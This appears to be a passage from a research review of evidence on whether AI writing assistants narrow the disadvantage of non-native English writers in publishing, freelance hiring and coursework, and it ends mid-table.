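(For Asian names at Asian institutions on arXiv, the article's text gives 43.0%. The caption to its figure gives 37.7% and attributes the 43.0% to all authors with East Asian names, so the table uses the caption's number.)

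At face value this is a large equalising effect. If two biologists each used to post ten preprints, the one in Asia would now post about 19 and the one in an English-speaking country about 14. Authors with Asian names at institutions in the US, UK, Canada and Australia differed significantly from those in Asia only on bioRxiv. The lack of a significant difference elsewhere would fit a language explanation if many of the authors in English-speaking countries also grew up speaking another language, but names are not enough to establish that.

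Writing help alone is unlikely to explain gains of this size. If drafting takes a fifth of the work on a paper, an assistant that removed all of that work would let the author finish 25% more papers, not 89%. The rest would have to come from other uses, such as coding or searching the literature, from authors posting work they would once have abandoned, or from a fault in the measurement.

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, found a fault in how Kusumegi and colleagues measured the gain in output after adoption. If a detector flags each paper at random with probability $p$, the chance that a month with $n$ papers contains at least one flag is $1-(1-p)^n$. When $p$ is 0.15, that is 15% for one paper and 48% for four. Kusumegi and colleagues dated adoption to the first month with a flagged paper, so it tends to fall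 in a busy month. The month before has no flagged papers, so it tends to be slow, while later months have no such restriction. Because they measured the gain from that slow month, an author's ordinary output afterwards looks like an increase.

If papers arrive at random around a constant average, output in the month before adoption is $1-p$ times its usual level, and the false gain is $1/(1-p)-1$. The detector flagged 14.7% of papers at its lower threshold, so $p = 0.147$ and the false gain is about 17%.

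Renault and colleagues also reran the arXiv analysis with their own version of the detector and found an average rise in output of about 43%. They then replaced the detector with rules unrelated to AI. Flagging abstracts that contained an ordinary word such as "data", "paper" or "find" produced a rise of about 45%, and flagging at random produced a rise of 35%. When they applied the detector itself to 2020 to 2022, a period almost entirely before chatbots, output still appeared to rise by 12%.

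Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (*A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, 2026) accepted that the fault is real but disputed its size. A random flag is more likely to catch prolific authors, and many of those are real adopters, so comparisons using random flags include part of any true gain. When they flagged authors at random at the detector's rate, the detector's estimate was still about 13% higher (95% interval 7% to 18%). They also tried designs that avoid the slow month. Authors whom the detector flagged in 2023 posted 17% more preprints in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022, or 25% more under a stricter threshold. That comparison has no control group, so it includes any general growth in submissions. Another design, whose control group included future adopters, gave a gain of 7%, which the researchers regard as a lower bound.

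A gain of between 7% and 25% is therefore more believable than the original 36%, but the assistant may not have caused even that gain. Someone with three finished datasets has a good reason to use a chatbot and would also have posted three papers without one. Kusumegi and colleagues make no causal claim for any of these estimates.

The fault inflates the estimated gain more for groups whose papers the detector flags more often, and the adoption figures suggest that it flags non-native authors more. Neither side discusses this. If the rates were 10% for native and 25% for non-native authors (invented numbers), an assistant with no effect would appear to raise output by 11% and 33% respectively. Some of the extra gain among authors in Asia may come from this fault. The reply does not re-estimate the gains by name or country, so the equalising effect in the table is much less secure than the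 overall one.

Liu and colleagues found a smaller link in their biomedical data. Among first authors, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of machine-written sentences was associated with about a quarter of a paper more over two years, and the link was somewhat stronger in non-English-speaking countries. But they measured each author's AI use by the paper with the highest share, and people who write more papers have more chances to produce one with a high share. Here too, greater output could be raising measured AI use.

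### Complex prose as a sign of quality

Kusumegi and colleagues also examined whether polished writing is still a sign of good research. They scored each manuscript's complexity from the length of its sentences and words, and checked whether preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication among unassisted papers but a lower chance among assisted ones. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for the 7,243 submissions to the 2024 ICLR conference and in counts of promotional language in the preprints.

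Economists would call complex academic prose a costly signal, meaning that readers treat it as evidence of ability because able people find it easier to produce. But a Japanese chemist with excellent results had to spend more time or money than a Scottish one to produce the same paragraph. Once a chatbot writes such paragraphs for free, readers can no longer use them to tell good work from bad, and the Japanese chemist no longer suffers for lacking them.

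That explains why the link between complexity and publication disappeared, but not why it reversed. Kusumegi and colleagues' explanation is that complex machine prose often disguises weak science. Complexity among assisted papers may also mostly reflect how much of the text the model wrote, and authors who rely on it most may be in a hurry or have the least to report. Either way, heavy rewriting would make a non-native author's strong paper resemble the weak ones. She could avoid this by correcting the errors and leaving the sentences plain.

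Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors who can no longer judge a paper by its prose will rely instead on the author's pedigree and institution. A biologist in Dhaka who can now submit flawless English might then lose out because of her university's name. Kusumegi and colleagues offer no data on this, and an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues suggests otherwise, since an author's institution had little effect on how scientists rated an abstract. Those scientists had only one abstract to read, though, while editors have less and less time for each paper. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* rose 42% after ChatGPT's release. The journal increased its deputy editors, who make the first cut, from six to eleven, and some still handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. Editors with that workload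 would be tempted to judge by reputation, whether or not any do so yet.

### Longer papers, fewer co-authors abroad

In *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration*, Ben-Zion, Cohen and Davidovitch (2026) counted words and authors instead of using detectors. They covered all 109,393 research articles that the multidisciplinary journal *PLOS ONE* published between 2019 and 2025 and had indexed by November 2025. They classed an article as native if its first author worked in the US, UK, Ireland, Australia, New Zealand or Canada.

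In 2019 the average native-led article had 7,161 words and the average non-native one 6,432, a gap of about 730 words. The gap averaged more than 700 words until 2022, then fell to 443 in 2025. Between 2022 and 2025, articles by first authors in Africa lengthened most (14.8%), followed by those from Asia (11.7%), while native-led articles lengthened by 5.3%. The number of references, however, rose by about 4% in both groups.

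It is hard to say how much good the extra words do, since they could be a fuller account of the methods or padding. Some of the narrowing may also come from a change in who publishes in *PLOS ONE*. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of articles with a first author in Asia rose by half, from 5,452 to 8,273, while native-led articles fell by about a quarter. The narrowing remains after adjustment for research field, but it is only just statistically significant (p = .040).

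The other change is in who writes together. Among articles with a non-native first author, the share with at least one co-author in an English-speaking country fell from 17.8% in 2019 to 12.2% in 2025. Ben-Zion and colleagues describe this as a 36% drop, but that is the fall in the odds. The share itself fell by 31%. The yearly odds ratios they report imply the following path:

| Year | Share with a co-author in an English-speaking country |
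|---|---|
| 2019 | 17.8% |
| 2020 | 16.1% |
| 2021 | 15.0% |
| 2022 | 16.5% |
| 2023 | 13.9% |
| 2024 | 12.3% |
| 2025 | 12.2% |

Ben-Zion et al. suggest that chatbots may be replacing colleagues who used to help with the English. This could benefit a Turkish oncologist who used to give an authorship to someone in Leeds in return for fixing her sentences, since she would keep more of the credit and no longer depend on a favour. But if the colleague in Leeds also knew which analysis the referees would ask for, had access to better equipment, and introduced her to the people who now review her grants, she would lose that help even if her English stayed as good. Papers with international co-authors generally get more citations, which suggests that such co-authors often contribute more than grammar.

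The timing doesn't fit the chatbot explanation very well. More than half of the fall after 2022 came in 2023. Journals usually take months to review a paper, so many articles published that year had a settled author list before or soon after ChatGPT came out in late November 2022. The drop in team size is also too big to be explained by the loss of co-authors in English-speaking countries. Articles with a non-native first author went from an average of 6.54 authors in 2022 to 6.06 in 2025, while native-led teams stayed at 6.61. Over the same period, the share of articles with an English-speaking-country co-author fell by about four percentage points. Even if every lost collaboration had removed three people, that would explain only about 0.13 of the 0.48-author drop. Most of the missing co-authors must have worked in non-English-speaking countries, though some may have been the local colleague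 with the best English.

Politics is another possible cause of the fall in collaboration. The US government's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, reduced co-authorship between American and Chinese scientists. Ben-Zion and colleagues doubt that it explains the fall, because collaboration peaked in 2019, after the initiative began, and because the decline after 2022 appears on every continent. The second reason is stronger, since papers published in 2019 often report projects that started years earlier, and the initiative's effects would take time to appear in publications.

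Their data cannot settle whether non-native authors gained independence or lost access, because an author list does not show what each person did. The author contribution statements that many journals now print might help. If the co-authors who disappeared had mostly done "review and editing", a gain in independence would look more likely.

### Citations and rejections

Extra preprints and longer articles help a non-native scientist's career only if journals accept the work and other people use it. Two comparisons from 2026 measure citations.

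Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, used a classifier to sort 69,209 articles in health informatics, the study of medical data and computing, into assisted and unassisted papers. They trained it on original abstracts and machine-rewritten versions, and set a strict threshold so that it would rarely label human writing as assisted. Papers labelled as assisted were more likely to have a first author outside the English-speaking countries. They also had longer reference lists drawn from a wider range of topics, and appeared in journals with somewhat higher impact factors. The researchers found no consistent difference in citations over equal periods after publication.

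The strict threshold makes this null result hard to interpret. If most biomedical papers now have some machine help, the "unassisted" group must include many assisted ones, and any true difference between the groups will look smaller than it is.

*Smaller, Younger, and More Visible* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did find a difference. The team scored 144,930 articles from PLOS and Nature Portfolio journals and matched high-scoring papers with low-scoring ones from the same journal and discipline whose authors had similar records. In their first year, high-scoring papers received roughly 18% more citations in PLOS journals and 10% more in Nature Portfolio journals. The team warns that a high score may partly reflect the authors' English or a professional editor's work. A laboratory that can pay for editing may also do better-funded research, which would attract citations with or without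 an assistant. Neither team set out to test whether non-native authors gain more citations than native ones.

Studies of published papers also leave out rejected manuscripts, and a language penalty would do the most damage through rejection. Gartenberg and colleagues are editors at *Organization Science* and could see the rejections. They ran the abstracts of 6,957 submissions from January 2021 to February 2026 through Pangram, a commercial AI detector that scores each text from 0 to 100%. The table covers manuscripts submitted after ChatGPT's release. In a desk rejection, an editor rejects a paper without sending it to reviewers.

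| AI score of the abstract | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Light use did no harm, and the small advantage of the 15–30% group could be chance. The under-15% group will include many authors who had some help. Gartenberg and colleagues, for example, used AI to outline their own article and find better phrasing, and it scored 8.8% after extensive editing by hand. So the poor results came from authors who let a model write much of the text. A non-native author who uses one to correct her grammar would probably fall into one of the first two rows.

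Teams whose members all worked outside the main English-speaking countries had a desk-rejection rate about 32 percentage points higher than other teams, after adjustment for AI use, readability, the editor and the date. The gap is far too large to be a language penalty alone, and Gartenberg and colleagues mention topic, theory and methods as other possible causes. AI use did not reduce the gap. Papers with fully machine-written abstracts were about 19 percentage points more likely to be desk-rejected than papers with fully human-written ones, and this difference was practically the same for both kinds of team.

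Among papers that reached reviewers, heavy AI use was associated with an 11-point higher chance of rejection for teams with an author in an English-speaking country. For other teams, the estimated difference was close to zero. The editors interpret this as non-native authors avoiding a second disadvantage rather than gaining a benefit. Another explanation is that assistance slightly improves non-native authors' papers, which offsets whatever makes heavily assisted papers worse, but the data can't show which explanation is right.

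When Gartenberg and colleagues compared manuscripts by the same author, the link between AI use and editorial decisions was no longer significant. This suggests that heavy users tend to submit weaker papers anyway, and that the software is not why those papers do badly. It also fits the view that complex assisted prose does badly because of who uses the assistance.

If assistants have reduced the language penalty at this journal, the 32-point difference in desk rejections should have shrunk since 2022. The published regressions don't show whether it has, because they pool the years before and after ChatGPT. Rerunning them separately for 2021 and 2025 would test this more directly than any count of preprints, although the mix of authors who submit has also changed.

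## What assistance changes in hiring

In 2021, before ChatGPT, a team of economists gave a writing assistant to some job applicants at random and tracked whom employers chose. Researchers who study journals, by contrast, usually have to guess which authors had help. The assistant in the experiment corrected text but did not draft it. Later research covers the years when almost any applicant could generate a fluent letter in seconds, and its results are less encouraging.

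### A writing aid for new freelancers

Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers’ Resumes Increases Hires*, ran an experiment in a large online labour market where employers hire freelancers for jobs such as design, writing, office work and programming. New freelancers fill in a profile that serves as a résumé. Of the 480,948 people who registered between 8 June and 14 July 2021, a random half got a writing aid in the profile's text box. The aid underlined words and phrases and, when the writer hovered over one, suggested a change to spelling, grammar, punctuation, word choice or tone. It could not write paragraphs or follow instructions.

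More than half of the people who registered never submitted a profile. The main results cover the 194,700 who wrote something in their profiles and had them approved by the platform. The aid did not affect who got that far, so the groups with and without it are still comparable. Over 80% of the 194,700 lived in countries where English is not the native language, and their profiles averaged about 70 words.

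Before looking at the experiment, the team examined 65,114 profiles of recently registered freelancers. Employers were less likely to hire people who made more errors per word, and this link was among the clearest for grammar mistakes. The link weakened but did not disappear after adjustment for the freelancer's hourly rate and type of work. Each extra error was associated with 1.4% less hiring. This comparison has the same weakness as the journal surveys, because a freelancer who writes carelessly may also work carelessly.

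Random assignment removes that problem. People with the aid made 5% fewer errors per word by the headline figure, or nearly 7% by the averages in the appendix. They sent no more applications than the others and did not ask for higher pay, so any difference in hiring came from employers. In their first 28 days, 3.34% of people with the aid found at least one job, compared with 3.09% of those without it, a relative gain of 8% (95% interval: 3% to 13%).

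The aided freelancers who found work also earned 10% more per hour ($19.01 against $17.25). Both groups had asked for about the same pay, and people rarely bargain on this platform. Wiles and colleagues conclude that employers chose people with higher rates from the aided group rather than paying the same people more.

The effect is a little odd in its size, because the aid removed only about a third of an error from a 70-word profile. If each error lowers hires by 1.4%, that should have raised hiring by about half a percent. Some errors may reduce hiring far more than the average one, as the Flemish recruiters' reaction to two planted misspellings suggests. The aid may also have improved the profiles in ways that an error count misses. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers’ Resumes Increases Hires*, the version published in *Management Science* in 2025, adds that the aided profiles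 were easier to read. Alternatively, the true effect may lie near the bottom of the interval.

Horton consulted for the platform, and the published version discloses that he and Wiles received funding from it, though no author took money from the company behind the writing aid. Random assignment and public data files limit how much these ties could have affected the main result.

### Who gained from it

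Wiles and colleagues also split the results by whether people logged in from the US, the UK, Canada or Australia, which they call Anglophone countries. The rates in this table are point estimates that come from adding the coefficients in their regressions.

| | Other countries | Anglophone countries |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per 100 words without the aid | 8.51 | 3.98 |
| Errors per 100 words with the aid | 7.89 | 3.92 |
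| Found a job in the first month without the aid | 2.63% | 5.14% |
| Found a job in the first month with the aid | 2.86% | 5.52% |
| Relative gain in hiring | 8.4% | 7.35% |

The writing aid removed about ten times as many errors from the profiles of people outside the Anglophone countries as from those of people in them. Yet the relative gain in hiring for people outside these countries was only one percentage point larger, and this difference is not statistically significant. Without the aid, employers were 1.95 times as likely to hire an Anglophone newcomer as a non-Anglophone one, and with it they were 1.93 times as likely.

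In percentage points, the estimated gap in hiring rates between Anglophone newcomers and those from other countries grew from 2.51 to 2.66 with the aid. For every 1,000 newcomers in each group, the aid got about four more Anglophones a job and about two more people from other countries. Because newcomers from other countries started at half the hiring rate, they needed roughly twice the relative gain to keep pace, a rise of about 14%. The 95% interval for the change in the gap runs from −0.25 to +0.56 points, so the aid could have narrowed the gap by a tenth or widened it by a fifth. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that correction helps non-native writers get hired, but none that it brings them closer to native writers' hiring rate.

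The result is weaker evidence of what thorough correction would do, because the aid closed only about an eighth of the difference in error rates. A typical profile from outside the Anglophone countries still had five or six errors in 70 words, most of which a chatbot would have removed.

The twofold difference in hiring is also not an outcome gap in this report's sense, because the two groups may not be equally good at the work. Some employers want a freelancer in their own time zone, and some are prejudiced. Login country is only a rough guide to language. For example, it puts an Irish designer in the non-Anglophone group. If much of the difference comes from things other than English, no writing aid could remove that part.

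### Does good writing show ability or reveal it?

Whether assistance helps an able non-native applicant depends on why employers prefer good writing. Good writing may signal ability because it is harder for less capable people to produce. If so, an assistant lets them produce equally polished profiles, and employers who trust the profiles are disappointed.

Wiles and colleagues favour what they call the clarity view, in which good writing makes evidence of ability easier to see but is not itself evidence. An employer may see a bookkeeper with ten years of experience as no better than a beginner if the profile is hard to follow, but notice the experience when the sentences are clearer.

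Their model of this view has strong workers and weak workers, and employers pay everyone what they expect the person to be worth. A strong worker can take the trouble to write a clear profile, which proves that she is strong. A weak worker has nothing to prove, so the effort would be wasted. The trouble costs some people more than others, but, unlike in the costly-signal model, the cost has nothing to do with how good they are at the job. Let $\theta_H$ and $\theta_L$ be what strong and weak workers are worth, $\gamma$ the share of workers who are strong, and $w_0$ the pay for someone with an unclear profile. A strong worker writes clearly if it costs her less than the raise she would get, which sets a cut-off $c^*$:

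$$c^* = \theta_H - w_0, \qquad w_0 = \theta_L + (\theta_H-\theta_L)\,\frac{\gamma\,(1-F)}{1-\gamma F}$$

Here $F$ is the share of strong workers whose cost is below the cut-off, and the fraction is the share of strong workers among people with unclear profiles.

Suppose strong workers are worth $20 an hour and weak ones $10, half of all workers are strong, and the cost of writing clearly is spread evenly between $0 and $20 (invented figures). Strong workers then write clearly if doing so costs them less than $5.86. The 29% who do so earn $20, and everyone else earns $14.14. If an assistant cuts every cost by 40%, the cut-off rises to $7.10 and 59% of strong workers write clearly. Pay for everyone else falls to $12.90, because fewer strong workers remain among them.

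A skilled applicant with weak English finds writing hard for a reason unrelated to her job. Under the clarity view, an assistant lets her separate herself from weaker applicants. Those weaker applicants lose out, as do strong ones who still do not write clearly.

The main evidence for the clarity view is that employers were no less satisfied with the people they hired. In post-job ratings that freelancers never see, employers gave an average of 8.63 out of 10 to those without the aid and 8.56 to those with it, a difference that was not significant. Employers rehired about 8% of each group, and total hours worked did not fall. Wiles and colleagues say this refutes the signalling view.

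The ratings are a weaker test than that. Only about 7% of the aided freelancers who found a job did so because of the help, so even if these extra hires had been much worse, the group's average would hardly have moved. The researchers give a formula for the extra hires' rating, which assumes that nobody else lost a job because of them. With the point estimates above, it gives about 7.6, a point below the rest. That estimate is so uncertain that the extra hires may have been just as good. The researchers' own simulation suggests only that they were unlikely to be 2.4 or more points worse.

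Wiles and colleagues do not rule out that writing signals ability in jobs where it is a large part of the work. Because the aid left most errors in place, profiles still distinguished careful writers from careless ones. The researchers expect more powerful tools to remove any value writing had as a signal of ability.

### When every applicant has a chatbot

In the 2021 experiment, people with the aid competed with people who had none. If an employer picked an aided applicant over an unaided one, that counted as a gain, even though no extra job was created. Wiles and colleagues could not measure this displacement. They expect it to be small because newcomers compete mostly with established freelancers, but any advantage that came from displacing others would shrink once everyone had the aid.

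*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) analysed about 61,000 small coding jobs on Freelancer.com, another large platform, from January 2021 to July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications for them. The average job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT made writing help widespread and 63 afterwards. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin explains that employers get around 60 applications within minutes, so any information beyond the price is valuable to them.

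Each application contains a price and a short written proposal. Galdin and Silbert used Meta's language model Llama 4 Maverick to score the proposals on nine questions. Five were about tailoring, such as whether the applicant had read the job post and understood its goal. Four were about general quality, including whether the English was clear and mostly grammatical. The tailoring questions counted double, so the question about English made up only one fourteenth of the total score. A proposal that the worker had copied almost word for word from an earlier one got no points for tailoring.

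Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation better helped an applicant as much as cutting the price by about $26, on jobs where the average bid was about $149. By the spring and summer of 2024, the same improvement was worth about $15. When the researchers separated the two sets of questions in the earlier data, they found that employers paid a premium for tailoring, while the premium for the four general criteria was not distinguishable from zero. This suggests that employers of programmers cared much more about whether an applicant had read the job post than about her grammar. It does not prove that fluency was worthless, because the general criteria also covered relevant skills, experience and tone.

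Tailoring was informative because it took effort, even though applicants spent only a minute and a half on a proposal on average. Workers who spent longer on a proposal tended to tailor it more and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. In April 2023 the platform introduced a tool that writes a proposal in one click. Among proposals written with it, those that took the least time were the most tailored. After ChatGPT's release, a tailored proposal no longer predicted a five-star rating, much as complex prose stopped indicating better preprints.

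To estimate the damage, Galdin and Silbert built a costly-signal model. In it, a worker of ability $a$ who puts in effort $e$ pays a cost of

$$C(e; a) = \frac{e^2}{2\exp(a)}$$

so the same effort costs an abler worker less, and she puts in more of it. Employers see only the proposal, which reflects effort imperfectly. The researchers fitted the model to the data from before ChatGPT and then simulated a market without proposals, in which employers choose by price and by visible characteristics such as reputation and country.

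In the simulation, employers hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Visible characteristics account for only about 3% of the differences in ability, so employers can't use them to find the best people. More able workers also tend to need higher pay, so they lose out when price matters more. The average winning bid falls by 5%. Employers gain less than 1% overall, because the lower pay more than makes up for the weaker workers.

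These figures are for a market where written proposals have become useless, but on Freelancer.com in 2024 a better proposal still had more than half of its old value. The researchers inferred from the model that employers would hire less able people, and did not observe this happening.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies the same writing tool more directly, using data on which applicants had access to it and which of them used it. The data cover 5.5 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September 2023. The paper measures how closely a letter is tailored to the job post by the overlap in their vocabulary, giving more weight to rare words. In a letter for a database migration job, for example, the word "migration" raises the score more than "experience" does.

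The tool came with the platform's $8.95-a-month plan and the more expensive ones. Cui and colleagues compared how the letters of people with and without access changed after the launch. Using the tool raised a letter's tailoring by 1.36 standard deviations. It also raised the chance of a callback (a private message from the employer) by 3.6 percentage points, from a baseline of about 7%. But the callback estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and the gain faded after two months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the launch, so the researchers also had to assume that GPT-4's effects had settled by the time the tool launched.

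People who had written the least tailored letters improved most, and the best writers gained 27% less than the worst. A tool that improves weak letters more than strong ones makes letters less useful to employers for judging applicants. After the tool launched, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 51%, and the link with job offers by 79%. Applicants wrote only 17% of letters with the tool, though they may have written some of the others with ChatGPT. Total hiring did not change detectably, so any jobs that users gained would probably have gone to other applicants.

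In Cui and colleagues' model, a tool that some applicants use can devalue everyone's letters. Employers cannot tell which letters had help, so they mark down every good letter, including those written without the tool, by the average boost from the tool times the chance that the writer used it. In the researchers' simulations, half the applicants have the tool, and it improves a letter by one standard deviation of worker productivity. With these values, a letter one standard deviation above average would suggest a worker half a standard deviation above average before the tool is available, but only 0.22 standard deviations above average afterwards.

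### Students, recruiters and ChatGPT

Graduates applying for permanent jobs have more to explain than freelancers competing for small, short ones. *Labor market signals* (2026), accepted by the *Journal of Labor Economics* in February, tested in two experiments whether ChatGPT helps with this. Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues recruited 137 students from Tilburg and Utrecht universities in spring 2024 and gave each an hour to write a cover letter for a real entry-level job description from Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. Only a randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT 3.5. Two recruiters from the company, who did not know about the two groups, graded each letter and rated how likely they were to invite the student to an interview.

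ChatGPT raised the letters' overall grade by 0.22 standard deviations, an effect significant only at the 10% level. The weakest letters improved most. The gains came mainly in the introduction and the closing. But recruiters' interview decisions depended most on clarity and on how well the student explained her motivation, and neither improved significantly. Nearly three quarters of the students with conversation records had asked ChatGPT for help with the motivation section.

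The letters written with ChatGPT had 37% fewer errors, but they used longer words and scored 12% lower on a standard readability scale. Abbas Nejad and colleagues think these changes offset each other in recruiters' judgments. The older aid had reduced errors and improved readability, which suggests that a non-native applicant may do better by asking a chatbot to fix her mistakes than by asking it to make her letter more impressive.

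ChatGPT did not significantly raise the stated chance of an interview, but the sample was far too small to detect an effect the size of the 8% gain in the 2021 experiment. The odds of a higher interview rating were an estimated 1.28 times as high with ChatGPT (95% interval about 0.7 to 2.2). The students also had fewer errors to correct, with 2.8 per 100 words in their unaided letters compared with 8 in the freelancers' profiles. Most of the students were probably non-native English writers, but they had studied in English at university, so we can infer little about applicants with weaker English.

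In the second experiment, 401 recruiters graded a selection of the letters. Some were told which letters students had written with ChatGPT, and others were told only that some of the letters had involved it. Knowing which letters were assisted made no difference to the grades on average, but recruiters who knew gave the best unaided letters higher marks and were more likely to invite the students who wrote them. Recruiters who weren't told did no better than chance at guessing which letters had involved ChatGPT. If employers require applicants to disclose assistance, a student who needs help with her English would lose access to the advantage that the best unaided letters receive.

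The researchers also asked ChatGPT to grade the letters, and it consistently gave higher scores to the ones it had helped write. An employer who screens applications with a chatbot might therefore reward assistance that human recruiters ignore.

### Do able non-native applicants gain or lose?

None of this research directly tests what happens to able non-native applicants when writing stops being informative, so any answer is an inference. Galdin and Silbert, like Cui and colleagues, measured tailoring, which a person with poor grammar can do well. The Dutch experiment did not compare native with non-native writers.

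A simple calculation shows what it depends on. Suppose an employer judges applicants by their letters, and an applicant of ability $a$ loses $d$ points because her English is weak. The employer rates her at $a-d$. If every letter becomes equally good and the employer has nothing else to go on, the best guess for each applicant is the average ability of the pool, $m$. She loses from the change if

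$$a - d > m$$

and gains otherwise. Say her ability is 80 and the average is 60. If her English costs her 10 points, the employer used to rate her at 70 and now rates her at 60, so she loses. If it costs her 30 points, she goes from 50 to 60 and gains. Correction alone would be better for her in either case. If an assistant fixed her English but the letters still reflected what each applicant knew about the job, she would get the full 80.

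Among non-native writers, skilled applicants with slightly imperfect English are therefore the most likely to lose from generated letters. Those whose English hid most of their ability could still gain. This second group may be large in ordinary hiring, since weak writing roughly halved an applicant's chances in the Swedish callback experiment. On Freelancer.com, employers seem not to have paid for fluency, so $d$ may be small and the first group more common.

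Galdin and Silbert's simulation may underrate skilled workers with weak English. It infers ability from the effort behind a proposal, adjusted for how good each worker's proposals usually are for the time spent. If a skilled programmer needs four minutes to write in English what others write in two, the adjustment treats her as having made a two-minute effort, so she looks less able than she is. Some of the workers in the bottom fifth of estimated ability, whom employers hire more often in the simulation, could be people like her. The adjusted effort did predict five-star jobs, so it captures some real ability, but Galdin and Silbert do not separate language from skill.

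Employers also always see more than an applicant's letter. Galdin and Silbert estimated how much employers valued applicants from different regions who asked the same price and signalled the same ability. Employers valued applicants from South Asia about $49 less than those from English-speaking countries, but applicants from European countries where English is not the main language about $26 more. These differences do not follow fluency, and the estimates cannot separate prejudice from differences in skill. Before ChatGPT, a South Asian programmer could make up about half of the $49 disadvantage with a proposal one standard deviation better than average. In 2024 the same improvement was worth $15, which would offset less than a third of the disadvantage if the disadvantage has not changed. On average, though, the simulation predicts that hiring will shift much less between groups with different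 visible characteristics than between ability levels. An able Indian programmer might lose work and a less able one gain it, with little change in how many Indians employers hire.

Employers can also turn to past reviews instead. Cui and colleagues found that the link between callbacks and an applicant's review score grew about 5% stronger after the tool's launch, although the link between job offers and review scores did not. Giving reviews more weight favours established freelancers over newcomers, who have none. It could also carry over any bias in the reviews. On the platform that Wiles and colleagues studied, employers privately rated freelancers from Anglophone countries about half a point higher out of 10 than other freelancers, but the data cannot show whether the higher-rated group did better work.

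Effort may still give applicants some advantage when they edit a generated draft. Most of the freelancers who used the tool submitted its letters with little or no editing. When the same person spent one standard deviation longer than usual editing a draft, their chance of an offer was 0.31 percentage points higher, about half the average rate for letters written with the tool. The editing may not have caused the difference, since people probably take more care over jobs that suit them. Cui and colleagues also found that people whose letters were more tailored before they had the tool spent more time editing its drafts. If editing does help, an applicant who can't easily tell what is wrong with an English paragraph will get less out of the same tool.

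## Students' grades, language learning and unequal quality of help

Students use the same chatbots as job applicants, but a course is supposed to teach them new skills. An assistant can improve students' essays without improving their English, and it might slow their learning. Most of the evidence is about the text students hand in, and much less is about their grades or their English a month later.

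### Student writing before and after ChatGPT

The largest study, *Whose ChatGPT?* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), compares what undergraduates at a public US university wrote before and after ChatGPT's release. It covers 1,140,328 posts that 16,791 students wrote for online course forums between autumn 2021 and March 2024. The posts were short assignments in 2,391 courses, and every student in the main sample had posted both before and after the release.

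The researchers measured writing quality with seven formulas, combined into three indices. Readability covers the length of words and sentences and the share of difficult words, lexical diversity covers the range of vocabulary, and syntactic complexity covers the number of clauses and how deeply they are nested. None of the formulas measures mistakes or whether a post makes sense. The readability formulas give higher scores to harder text, and the researchers do not mention reversing them. So "better" writing here mostly means more elaborate writing, which isn't always what readers want. In the Dutch experiment with cover letters, ChatGPT made the prose harder to read and did not clearly help the students who used it.

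Yu and colleagues defined "linguistically disadvantaged" students in three ways. They separately compared international with domestic students, students who spoke another language at home with those who spoke English, and students in the bottom quarter of writing scores at entry with those in the top quarter. About 15% of the sample were international students and 24% did not speak English at home. The bottom quarter will include some native speakers, so the third comparison is less directly about non-native writers.

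Their model for each index can be simplified to

$$Y = \beta_1\,\text{After} + \beta_2\,(\text{After}\times\text{Dis}) + \beta_3\,\text{Dis} + \text{adjustments}$$

where "After" marks posts written since ChatGPT's release and "Dis" marks students in the disadvantaged group. $\beta_3$ is the old gap between the groups, and $\beta_2$ is how much more the disadvantaged group improved. The adjustments cover the assignment's topic, the course and the student's year of study.

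Everyone's scores rose a little in the first half of 2023, then by 0.086 to 0.162 standard deviations between October 2023 and March 2024. In the later period, disadvantaged students improved by 0.088 standard deviations more than their peers on average, and by 0.298 more in the most favourable comparison. They had trailed by 0.043 to 0.209 standard deviations before the release, so the gap closed or reversed in some comparisons. These changes are small. In a ranking of 100 students, 0.088 equals three or four places and 0.298 about twelve.

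Within the disadvantaged groups, students from low-income families improved on average by 0.025 standard deviations less than better-off students. Students whose parents had not gone to college improved by 0.015 standard deviations less than those whose parents had. KQED's *Who Are the Biggest Early Beneficiaries of ChatGPT?* describes the gains as concentrated among high-income students, which overstates differences this small.

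The researchers did not observe anyone using AI. Yu told KQED that he inferred it because nothing else seemed likely to cause such a change. The general rise, which grew as chatbots became familiar, fits that explanation well. It is less certain that AI narrowed the gap. All the students were further into their degrees by the later period, and the model adjusts for year of study by the same amount in both groups. If international students normally catch up after two years of studying in English, $\beta_2$ would include that effect. Comparing how fast these students and cohorts from before chatbots caught up would show how much of the narrowing is new.

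There is even less evidence about grades. Yu and colleagues found no significant change in them and had not expected one, because forum posts count for little and about 45% of the assignments awarded either full marks or none. They predict larger effects on higher-stakes work but have not measured any.

### Better text and better English

It is equally plausible that writing assistants help students learn English and that they hinder it. When a checker changes "three week" to "three weeks", the student sees the mistake in her own sentence while she still remembers what she meant. A teacher with ninety essays might not mark it for a fortnight. But a student who asks for a finished paragraph never has to search for a word, choose a tense or discover that she can't say what she means. The same chatbot can do both, so what she learns probably depends on what she asks it for.

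The best summary of the experiments is *Can algorithm-based feedback help students to write better?*, a meta-analysis published in April 2026. It pools 33 studies from 2011 to 2024 of secondary-school and university students who received automated feedback, from older grammar checkers to chatbots. The overall effect was $g = 0.36$, where $g$ is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. At that size, an average student with feedback would outscore about 64% of those without it.

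| Outcome | Straight after the feedback period | At a later test |
|---|---|---|
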